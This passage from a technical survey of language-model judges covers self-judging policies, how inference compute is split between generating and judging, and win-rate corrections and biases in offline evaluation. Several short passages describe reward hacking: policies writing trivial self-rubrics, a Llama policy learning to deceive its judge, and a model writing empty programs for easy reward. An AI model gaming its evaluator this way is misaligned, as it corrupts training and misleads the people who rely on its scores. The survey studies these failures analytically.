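3. Acting as the critic, it compares the answers in pairs using the rubrics and ranks them.
4. The trainer uses the ranking to update the policy.
5. Meanwhile, K2 answers prompts that have exact checks, and the trainer uses these answers and their known results to keep updating the critic.

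A developer that uses one model as both policy and judge doesn't have to train another model or keep a second set of weights in memory, although the judgements still take time to generate. A company training its most capable model may have no stronger judge available. A judge that improves along with the policy is also less likely to fall behind it. DeepSeek says that such a judge can apply the policy's own reasoning ability to unfamiliar tasks, which reduces the need for human labels.

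A model's preference for its own writing is less of a problem when it judges its own answers during training than when it compares answers from different models. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so any bonus the judge gives equally to all of them cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean. A bias toward some of those answers over others still affects training. For example, if the model tends to score confident answers higher, training will reinforce them, and the update may also strengthen that preference in the judge.

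A policy and judge that share weights also share gaps in knowledge. A policy that has learned a false historical claim may include it in an answer and then approve it as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, some self-judging policies received more approval without becoming noticeably more accurate. Changes in the judge make such problems harder to notice, because a rising score could mean the answers have improved or the judge has become more lenient.

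Moonshot's fifth step is meant to counter this by tying the critic to outcomes that the model's arguments can't change. Its value for open-ended tasks depends on whether learning to recognise correct mathematics or code also improves judgement of work such as essays. DeepSeek-GRM's gains from mathematical preference data suggest that it can, at least for accuracy on stored answers. Moonshot doesn't report how K2 performed without the updates.

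*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compares self-judging with an external judge more directly. Its 4-billion-parameter policy model divides tasks into subtasks and receives a reward based on a new rubric for each subtask. The external judge is Kimi, a far larger model. The table shows average success on the TextCraft-Synth benchmark.

| Who writes the rubric | Who scores with it | Success |
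|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Policy | 71.41% |
| Policy | Policy | 72.26% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| Policy, trained to write rubrics | Policy | 74.84% |

Without special training, self-judging was less than a point behind using Kimi for both roles. Training the policy to write better rubrics put self-judging 1.74 points ahead, with most of the advantage on the hardest tasks. Kimi received no such training, so this doesn't show that a small model is inherently a better judge of itself. The training also relied on comparing verifiably successful attempts with failed ones, which isn't possible for most open-ended requests.

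Performance got worse when rubrics were rewarded only for spreading out the scores of different attempts. A rubric that asked whether a plan was long could produce a wide range of scores without separating plans that work from plans that don't.

A policy that writes its own criteria also has an incentive to make them easy to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a policy to write a rubric before its answer, then rewards the answer for meeting both that rubric and a "golden" rubric from an existing dataset. The paper warns that the policy could write a few trivial criteria to increase its reward. According to the paper, the golden rubric should indirectly encourage better criteria because training optimises both rewards together.

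That may not be enough. For example, two equally good answers might each meet 60 per cent of the golden rubric. One comes with five demanding criteria of its own and meets three, for a score of 0.6. The other comes with two trivial criteria, such as being written in English and addressing the topic, and meets both, for a score of 1. If the trainer adds these scores to the golden-rubric scores, the totals are 1.2 and 1.6, so training favours the easy criteria. Kimi K2's design limits this risk because Moonshot supplies the rubrics, so the policy can only interpret them.

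## Experiments that divide inference compute between policy and judge

A judge can improve a policy's answers without training the policy further. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one the judge rates best. Inference-time co-scaling, the second use that Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed, would give both models more compute. If the budget is fixed, however, every judgement uses compute that could have gone towards another answer or longer reasoning in the existing ones.

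### What a fixed budget buys

If the policy writes N answers and the judge assesses each of them k times, the total cost is

$$B = N c_a + N k c_j$$

where c_a is the average cost of writing an answer and c_j the average cost of a judgement. Longer answers raise c_a, and longer judgements raise c_j.

Suppose the policy writes two independent answers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Both are right in a quarter of cases and both are wrong in another quarter, so the judge's choice matters only in the remaining half. If it picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability 0.7, the chance of success is

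$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.60$$

The majority of three independent votes is right on 78.4 per cent of mixed pairs, and the majority of five is right on 83.7 per cent. The table is based on the assumptions that judging an answer takes as much inference compute as writing one, and that each vote on a pair counts as two judgements.

| Answers | Votes per comparison | Cost, in answers | Chance of success |
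|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 0.668 |
| 4, in a knockout | 1 | 10 | 0.696 |

More votes cannot raise the success rate for two answers above 0.75, because both answers are wrong in a quarter of cases. With four answers, the limit rises to 0.9375. A knockout among four answers with only one vote per comparison has a higher success rate than five votes on two answers, and it uses less compute.

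The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when one model judges the same pair repeatedly. Suppose one mixed pair in five contains a wrong answer so persuasive that the judge always prefers it, and the judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the others. Its average accuracy is still 0.7, but three votes now give a success rate of 0.633 and five give 0.644, and the ceiling falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If the judge always made the same choice on a given pair, extra votes would not help. DeepSeek-GRM's gains from voting levelled off after about eight votes, which is consistent with correlated mistakes, although independent votes also have diminishing returns.

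The policy's mistakes can also be correlated. If the policy misreads the question, all four answers may be wrong for the same reason, so the true ceiling is below 0.9375.

### Judging compared with majority voting

For questions with a short final answer, a system can sample many answers and return the most common one without using a judge. This is called self-consistency or majority voting. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal et al., 2025) tested whether a generative judge is a better use of the same compute. One model both wrote and judged the answers. The system averaged the judge's scores for each answer and returned the one with the highest average.

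Their cost formula is a version of the one above. If a judgement is λ times as long as an answer, then S answers with V judgements each cost

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

The trained judges could write twice as much per judgment as the policy could per answer, so λ was 2. Writing 4 answers and judging each one 32 times therefore takes as much compute as writing 260 answers. Earlier studies had compared judging with majority voting at equal numbers of answers, which leaves out the compute used for judging. When only answers were counted, the judge matched majority voting with a quarter as many.

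At equal compute, majority voting outperformed the judge at low budgets, and the judge did better only at high ones. The table shows how much more compute the judge needed to match majority voting's best result and to beat it by the margin in the last column. Some judges were trained for the task, and others were only prompted.

| Model and test | To match | To beat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
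| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Almost double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, majority voting stopped improving at around 128 answers. Until then, sampling more answers was a better use of inference compute than a judge. After that, the judge was the only one of the two methods that could still raise accuracy.

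The size of the judge's advantage is less certain than the order in which the two methods win. Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH, and AIME 2025 has only 30, so a margin of 2.5 per cent on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. The compute formula counts only the tokens that the models generate, but a judge also has to process each answer before assessing it, so it uses somewhat more compute than the formula gives.

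Once the budget is large enough for a judge to be worthwhile, both numbers should grow, but the number of answers should grow faster. In tests with up to 128 answers and 128 judgements of each, the best division followed

$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the inference compute, the system should write about 3.7 times as many answers and judge each one about 2.5 times as often. These figures come from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Singhi and colleagues also found with other models that the number of answers should grow faster than the number of judgments per answer.

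Judges help most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the judge improved on majority voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) explains that when most of the sampled answers to a question were right, majority voting chose a right one more than 99 per cent of the time, so a learned selector had almost nothing to add. A selector can justify its extra compute only on questions where the right answer appears among the samples but is in the minority.

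### Scalar models as a cheaper alternative

A scalar model can provide some of a generative judge's benefit with very little compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model to score answers written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME 2025, writing 32 answers took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem. Scoring all 32 with the scalar model added 2 per cent to this, while judging each once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative judge, added 155 per cent.

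Picking the answer that the scalar model scored highest gave 60.8 per cent accuracy with 32 answers, compared with 66.6 per cent for majority voting. The scores became useful when the researchers combined the two methods in weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all answers that reach the same result and picks the result with the highest total. For example, three answers might give 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, two might give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and one might give 20, with a score of 0.95. The most common result is 12 and 20 has the highest single score, but weighted voting returns 15, because the totals are 1.3 for 12, 1.7 for 15 and 0.95 for 20. On AIME 2025, weighted voting reached 68.8 per cent, and a variant that penalises rare results reached 69.1 per cent.

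This scalar variant led Heimdall, a generative judge with the same penalty, by 6.1 percentage points at a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. Heimdall took the lead only above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, in its best configuration of two judgements per answer. That budget covers about 34 answers with the scalar method but only eight or nine with Heimdall. Measured by time on a single GPU, Heimdall took the lead at 22.5 minutes. The scalar method's 15.3-point lead, which the paper headlines, occurred at 13.8 minutes and had shrunk to 2.8 points by 15.7 minutes, so it is a poor guide to the typical difference.

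*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that compute is better used for judging than for generating more answers. Reasoning models judged 8 answers per question, while scalar models chose from 64, which made the total compute roughly comparable. Averaged over seven benchmarks and three policies, the best reasoning judge reached 52.0 per cent and the best scalar model 50.6, compared with 38.2 for a single answer. The same judge also led on questions in economics, engineering and law.

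Different baselines explain most of the disagreement. In this study, scalar models chose a single winner from the extra answers, a method that did worse than majority voting in the experiments of Montgomery and colleagues. The study's full results do not include majority voting. A judge can therefore beat a scalar model's choice from 64 answers and still be a worse use of compute than choosing the most common answer.

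The study does show that sampling more answers can lower accuracy when the selector is weak. With one 8-billion-parameter scalar model as the selector, accuracy rose to 40.2 per cent with two answers but fell to 35.5 per cent with 64, below the accuracy of a single answer. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the model overrates.

The judge's share of the budget can also go to more judgements or more thorough ones. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution, QwQ-32B scored 74.5 when it assessed the whole solution once and 76.8 with eight votes. Checking each step separately took about as much compute as eight votes, since solutions averaged 7.6 steps, and scored 79.3. Separate checks make the judge examine every step, including any it might overlook in every vote on the whole solution.

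More recent results also favour counting answers over asking a single judge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selects answers by the consensus of several different models. In one of its comparisons, a single model acting as a verifier scored lower than majority voting on five of seven benchmarks, tied on one and led by 0.1 points on the last. The consensus method beat or tied the verifier on every benchmark, and beat majority voting wherever scores weren't already close to the maximum. This may be because models from different families share fewer mistakes. The comparisons measure accuracy without holding compute equal.

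All of these experiments use questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, and majority voting works best on such questions. Open-ended tasks have no most common answer to count, so the budgets at which a judge beats majority voting don't apply to them. For those tasks, the alternatives to a judge are a scalar reward model or a single longer answer.

### Judging partial answers

A system can also use scores while the policy is still writing, so that it doesn't waste compute on finishing bad answers. One method, Sequential Monte Carlo, works as follows:

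1. The policy writes the first step of N answers.
2. A reward model scores each partial answer.
3. The system draws N partial answers at random from this set, with probabilities proportional to how much each score changed in the last step. It may draw promising ones several times and drop weak ones.
4. The policy writes the next step of each answer, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete.

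Errors in the scores could build up over a long answer. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove how accurate the scores must be to prevent this. The aim is to produce each complete answer s with probability

$$\tilde{\pi}(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, \phi(s)$$

where π_ref is the policy's own probability and φ is the final reward. An ideal score for a partial answer would be the average final reward over all the ways the policy might complete it. It would therefore also equal the average ideal score one step later. The proof rests on two assumptions about the actual scores:

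- A single step never changes the score by more than a factor of L.
- The score of every partial answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score after one more step. The quantity ε is called the Bellman error.

If a partial solution scores 0.5 but its continuations average 0.6 one step later, ε is at least 0.2.

Zhu and Lu first show what no method can avoid. If a system can only sample from the policy and query the scores, its running time in the worst case grows at least as fast as (1 + ε) to the power 2T/3, where T is the number of steps. Without the second assumption, the base is L instead of 1 + ε. They then show that Sequential Monte Carlo comes within a total variation distance δ of the target, meaning that the probability of any set of answers is off by at most δ, if it keeps at least

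$$N = \frac{L^6\, T\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

partial answers. If ε is no larger than about 1/T, the exponential factor stays below a constant however long the answer is, and the total cost grows only with the square of T. Approximate scores are then good enough to turn an exponential search into a manageable one.

For a 30-step answer, the exponential factor in this formula is about 300 when ε is 1/30 and about 60 trillion when ε is 0.2. The corresponding factors in the lower bound are about 2 and 38. The bounds are too far apart for a developer to use them to choose how many answers to keep, but both imply that longer answers need more accurate scores at every step.

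The second assumption is hard to satisfy because it covers every partial answer the policy could write, including very unlikely ones. A judge that badly misjudges a single kind of opening would violate it. The theorem also takes the final reward as given and allows errors only in the scores of partial answers, so its guarantee does not cover a judge that overrates finished answers, which is how policies exploited their judges in the controlled experiments. The main text proves its results but does not test them on a language model.

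Another 2026 analysis, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explains why always keeping the highest-scoring partial answer is risky. Among many candidates, the highest-scoring one tends to have the most favourable scoring error, so the search turns random errors into a systematic bias. Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, tolerates more of these errors but doesn't remove the bias.

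*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by making the choice of each step random. The policy proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for how likely the step is to be correct and one for how likely the answer is to succeed from there. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It generates several answers this way and takes a majority vote. The paper reports higher average accuracy than majority voting alone or beam search.

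Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the accepted steps follow the intended distribution, but the proof is exact only when the system accepts one of the five proposals. With the mildest guidance, the system rejected all five in about 46 per cent of steps, which they call relatively infrequent. The experimental results therefore support the method better than the proof does.

Scalar models guide these searches. Running a generative judge after every step would take far more compute, so checking less often would help. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), checking only every few steps became more competitive as the budget grew. On AIME, checking every fourth step reached a similar peak accuracy to checking every step, with less compute.

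### Using judgements to revise answers

Selection uses only the ranking from a written judgement. A judgement that describes a specific error could also help the policy correct it. Revision can succeed even when every answer is wrong, so the ceiling in the first example no longer applies. However, revision adds the risk that the policy will change a right answer into a wrong one.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, measured both effects with Qwen3-4B. After solving a problem, the model devised at least two checks of its answer and revised the answer only if a check failed. In one version, a small classifier decided which answers were worth checking. They compared checking with raising the token limit for the first attempt. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

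| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

Checking raised accuracy by about 17 points, but a longer first attempt raised it by about as much and used 28 per cent fewer tokens than selective checking. Results on GSM8K suggest that much of the benefit came from giving the model room to finish rather than from finding mistakes. Only 38 of the 1,319 first attempts there had run out of tokens, and checking raised accuracy on those from 15.8 to 52.6 per cent. On the finished attempts, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.6 per cent.

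On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 per cent. It corrected fewer than 2 per cent of the answers and changed almost 6 per cent from right to wrong. Majority voting over five answers raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent but used about five times the compute of a single attempt. In all these tests the model checked its own work, and a stronger judge might do better.

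The value of revision also depends on whether the policy can use the feedback. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests this on programs that require a formal proof of correctness, using error messages from a proof checker. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over repeated rounds of repair, but gpt-oss-120b did better with fresh attempts than with repair at equal compute. The proof checker's messages are reliable, so repair would probably be even less useful with a judge that sometimes reports nonexistent errors.

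*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes a safeguard against harmful revisions. The judge ranks the first set of answers, and the system keeps the winner. The policy then uses the judge's findings to write more candidates, and the judge chooses again from the enlarged set. A bad revision harms the result only if the judge prefers it to the original winner.

### Scaling policy and judge together in training

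Several methods train the policy and the judge together. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this for revision on tasks that have no exact check. A critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the policy revises the answer in response to each. The critic's reward depends on whether a critique is valid, addresses a specific problem and leads to a change. The policy then learns from revisions that a judge preferred to the originals, and critic and policy training alternate for three rounds. The critic's rewards come from gpt-oss-120b, which a Llama policy learned to deceive in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. The critic and policy could therefore improve by that model's standards without becoming more useful.

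Training the judge along with the policy seems to keep it from becoming less accurate as the policy changes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the policy changed, and updating the verifier gave better policies on all five benchmarks. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes a similar design, RL-Tango, which trains a policy and a generative verifier with GRPO. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model as both policy and judge, much as Kimi K2 and URPO do.

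*$V_1$* (2026) jointly trains one model to write programs and to compare them in pairs, and rewards comparisons that agree with the programs' test results. If some training pairs contain two wrong programs, the model may learn to write empty programs, because it can easily recognise them as wrong and earn a high reward for judging them. When the pairs were chosen to avoid this, joint training improved the programs even without selection afterwards, and selection improved further as the model made more comparisons.

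These results concern updating both models, which is different from scaling the compute of both. A test of co-scaling in training would have to vary the number of rollouts and the number of votes per rollout while keeping total compute constant. If a judgement takes as much compute as a rollout, 16 rollouts with one vote each, 8 with three votes and 4 with seven votes all use the same amount. *RRC* reports policy gains from extra votes, but these don't show which split is best, because the number of rollouts stayed at eight while the number of judgements rose eightfold.

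The best division of compute for selection may also be wrong for training. Selection needs only one good answer and a judge that can identify it, whereas GRPO uses every reward in the group, so extra votes from the judge could be more valuable in training than at inference time.

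## Judges as offline evaluators of finished models

Comparing finished models is the simplest of the three proposed uses, because no model trains on the verdicts. Latency hardly matters, and the cost can be small. For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected more than 50,000 verdicts from five commercial models for about $157. The main risk is that the judge's mistakes favour one of the models.

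### From stored answers to a win rate

A typical comparison of two models works like this:

1. The researcher chooses prompts that resemble the models' intended use and that neither model trained on.
2. Each model answers every prompt.
3. The judge sees both answers without the models' names and picks the better one. It then judges them again in the opposite order.
4. If the same answer wins both times, its model gets 1 point and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets half a point.
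5. A model's average score over all the prompts is its win rate.

A researcher can rank many models by comparing each one's responses with those of the same baseline model, as AlpacaEval2 does. This takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. However, if two models each beat the baseline 60 per cent of the time, one may still beat the other more often than not when they are compared directly.

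With n prompts and no ties, the standard error of a win rate w is √(w(1-w)/n). At a win rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval2 and about 10 points for 100 prompts. These margins account only for the choice of prompts, so adding prompts narrows them but does not correct for a biased judge.

### Accuracy on single answers and on whole models

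Suppose model A gives the better answer to 45 per cent of prompts and model B to the other 55 per cent. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes all favour A, gives A a win rate of 55 per cent and wrongly ranks it first. Another judge is right only 70 per cent of the time, whichever model's answer is better. It gives A a win rate of 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48 per cent, so it ranks the models correctly. However, its lower accuracy shrinks the measured gap. A's win rate is now only 2 points below 50 per cent, and the researcher needs about 2,400 prompts to bring the margin of error down to that size.

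Han and Kim tested both kinds of accuracy on 4,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The conversations covered nine models. In the table, kappa measures agreement with individual votes, and Kendall's tau measures agreement with the ranking that the votes produce. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Judge | Kappa, single votes | Tau, ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
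|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost as the voters did. Kappa somewhat understates how good all five judges are. The study left out conversations in which the user declared a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. A single vote is also a noisy measure of quality, but the noise averages out over many votes.

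Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before collecting the verdicts, but it was 0.67, so a ranking can depend heavily on the choice of judge. More verdicts might not have helped. Voters clearly preferred one model in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference on 22 of these pairs with only 25 verdicts each, whereas eight pairs required samples of at least 50 human votes. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

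The larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the small one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from voters' mistakes. Luna may also have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

Other studies report much closer agreement. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.907 between the judge and human experts. When three judges scored the same 1,300 samples, their rankings correlated at 0.847 or higher. Experts may apply more consistent standards than anonymous voters, which would raise kappa even if the judge were no better. The correlations between judges show only that they agree with each other, and a shared bias could also cause that agreement.

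A rank correlation can also be high even when the judge misorders the best models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of judges for search systems, points out that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems vary widely in quality. If a judge ranks ten models correctly except for reversing the top three, it gets 42 of the 45 pairs right and Kendall's tau is 0.87, but it ranks the third-best model first.

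### Correcting the win rate

A judge that is equally likely to err whichever model gave the better answer pulls measured win rates towards 50 per cent. If model A gives the better answer on 60 per cent of prompts and the judge picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time, A wins 48 per cent of comparisons deservedly (0.8 × 60) and 8 per cent by mistake (0.2 × 40), so its measured win rate is 56 per cent.

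In general, if θ is A's true win rate, the measured rate is

$$p = \theta q_A + (1-\theta)(1-q_B)$$

where q_A is the probability that the judge is right when A's answer is better, and q_B the probability that it is right when B's is better. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.56 + 0.8 - 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 - 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, which recovers the true 60 per cent.

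The formula comes from medical screening, where it corrects for tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. People label a sample of comparisons, and the judge's verdicts on that sample give estimates of q_A and q_B. Because these are only estimates, they add to the uncertainty of the result:

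$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_B(1-q_B)}{m_B}}{(q_A+q_B-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons the judge makes, and m_A and m_B are the numbers of labelled comparisons in which people preferred A and B. With 1,000 judgements and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate in the example is 60 per cent with a margin of error of about 10.7 points. Unlimited judgements would reduce this only to 9.4 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

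If the researcher ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen comparisons, the margin would be only 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues find that a judge equally reliable in both directions must be right more than about 85 per cent of the time before this correction can beat using the human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

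The correction removed most of the bias in a test that used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six older models' win rates on Chatbot Arena. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 per cent of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of the human labels. It starts from the win rate according to people and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

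$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The two terms in brackets are the judge's win rates for A on all comparisons and on the labelled ones. Suppose people prefer A in 60 per cent of the labelled comparisons, while the judge prefers A in 54 per cent of those and 56 per cent of all comparisons. The labelled sample seems to have been slightly unfavourable to A, so the estimate rises above 60 per cent. The size of the increase depends on λ, which the method chooses to minimise the estimate's variance. If the judge is little better than chance, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

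For the judge that is right 80 per cent of the time, λ is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 61.2 per cent. With 200 labels and unlimited judgements, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 310 labels, so the judge reduces the number needed by roughly a third. Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that such methods can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates.

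### When one model misleads the judge more often

Suppose B writes in a confident style that the judge favours. A's answer is still better on 60 per cent of prompts. The judge picks A's answer only 70 per cent of the time when it is better, but picks B's 90 per cent of the time when B's is better. The judge is right on 78 per cent of all prompts, almost as often as before, but A's measured win rate falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 46 per cent.

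A researcher who assumes that the judge is still right 80 per cent of the time in both directions would adjust this to 43 per cent, which is even further from the true figure. The formula gives the correct 60 per cent with the rates of 70 and 90 per cent, but finding those rates requires human labels for these two models' answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure with real models. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions as correct or incorrect, and the answer key gave the models' true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points. The shared correction used one set of error rates for both models, while PPI++ used separate labels for each.

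| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | -12.7 | -33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | -11.5 | -21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | -4.6 | -8.9 | -0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | -3.8 | -5.7 | -0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected scores put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction widened Qwen's false lead. Both confidence intervals excluded a tie, so the wrong ranking looked reliable. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about three times its true size.

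Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J for each model before trusting a correction. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which is a clear warning against trusting the correction. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that didn't exist. So when two models are nearly equal, passing this check isn't enough to make the correction trustworthy.

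Lee and colleagues favour the shared correction because it remains valid when new models are better or worse than the models whose answers people labelled, whereas PPI++ needs fresh labels. Their argument assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results show how badly the method can fail when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. Checking this assumption requires labels for each model, which undoes much of the reduction in labelling.

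### Measured biases

Han and Kim measured two biases in their five judges. The middle column shows how often a judge reached the same verdict in both orders. They measured preference for a provider by calculating how much higher a judge scored that provider's models than voters did. The last column gives this figure for the judge's own provider minus the average for the others, in percentage points.

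| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Preference for its own provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | +19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | -13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | -3.9 |

Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 11 to 21 per cent of comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders stops the order from favouring either model but produces more ties.

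Preference for related models is harder to remove. None of these judges had written any of the answers, so the figures reflect a preference for answers from related models. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But model family doesn't explain every difference between judges and voters. Haiku scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did, and OpenAI's Luna scored them 24.5 points higher. *LLMEval-Fair* found no family bias, with differences of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. Fiedler's Gemma 4 judge underrated the older Gemma model.

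A judge can also evaluate its own answers. Arena (2026), the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that measurements of self-preference often mix a preference for the judge's own answers with a failure to recognise mistakes. A model that can't solve a problem may give a wrong answer and then, as the judge, miss the error, but it might accept the same error from any other model. Roytburg and colleagues estimate that correcting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6 per cent. A reference answer could help a judge that lacks knowledge, but might do little about a preference for its own style.

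*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias without human judges by pairing answers with very similar scores. If the paired answers are equally good, a judge's consistent preference for its own must be bias. The method depends on the scores being fair.

AlpacaEval2 corrects for a judge's bias toward long answers by estimating how much a difference in length affects the verdict and then predicting the win rate for answers of equal length. This stops a model from winning just by writing more, but it may also penalise a model whose longer answers are better because they are more complete. Formatting and tone need similar checks because the length correction does not account for them.

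Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias, but the scores can be too close together and inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often scored above 8 and rejected ones only slightly lower. Even the most stable judges gave their usual rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Scores that are too close together are the more serious problem, because a small bias towards one model can outweigh the real difference in quality.

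Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces these biases. The reasoning judges may lead on RM-Bench because they are less swayed by style or because they find more errors. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) argues for reasoning in pairwise judging, but a judge can become more accurate without becoming fairer to both models. In Han and Kim's study, Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly and were the least affected by order, yet both favoured Anthropic's models. They were also larger than the other judges, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

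### Profiles of a model's weaknesses

A win rate shows which model is better but not why. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles before it scores answers, so Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest collecting the principles from every comparison a model loses to create a readable profile of its weaknesses. They do not report testing the idea.

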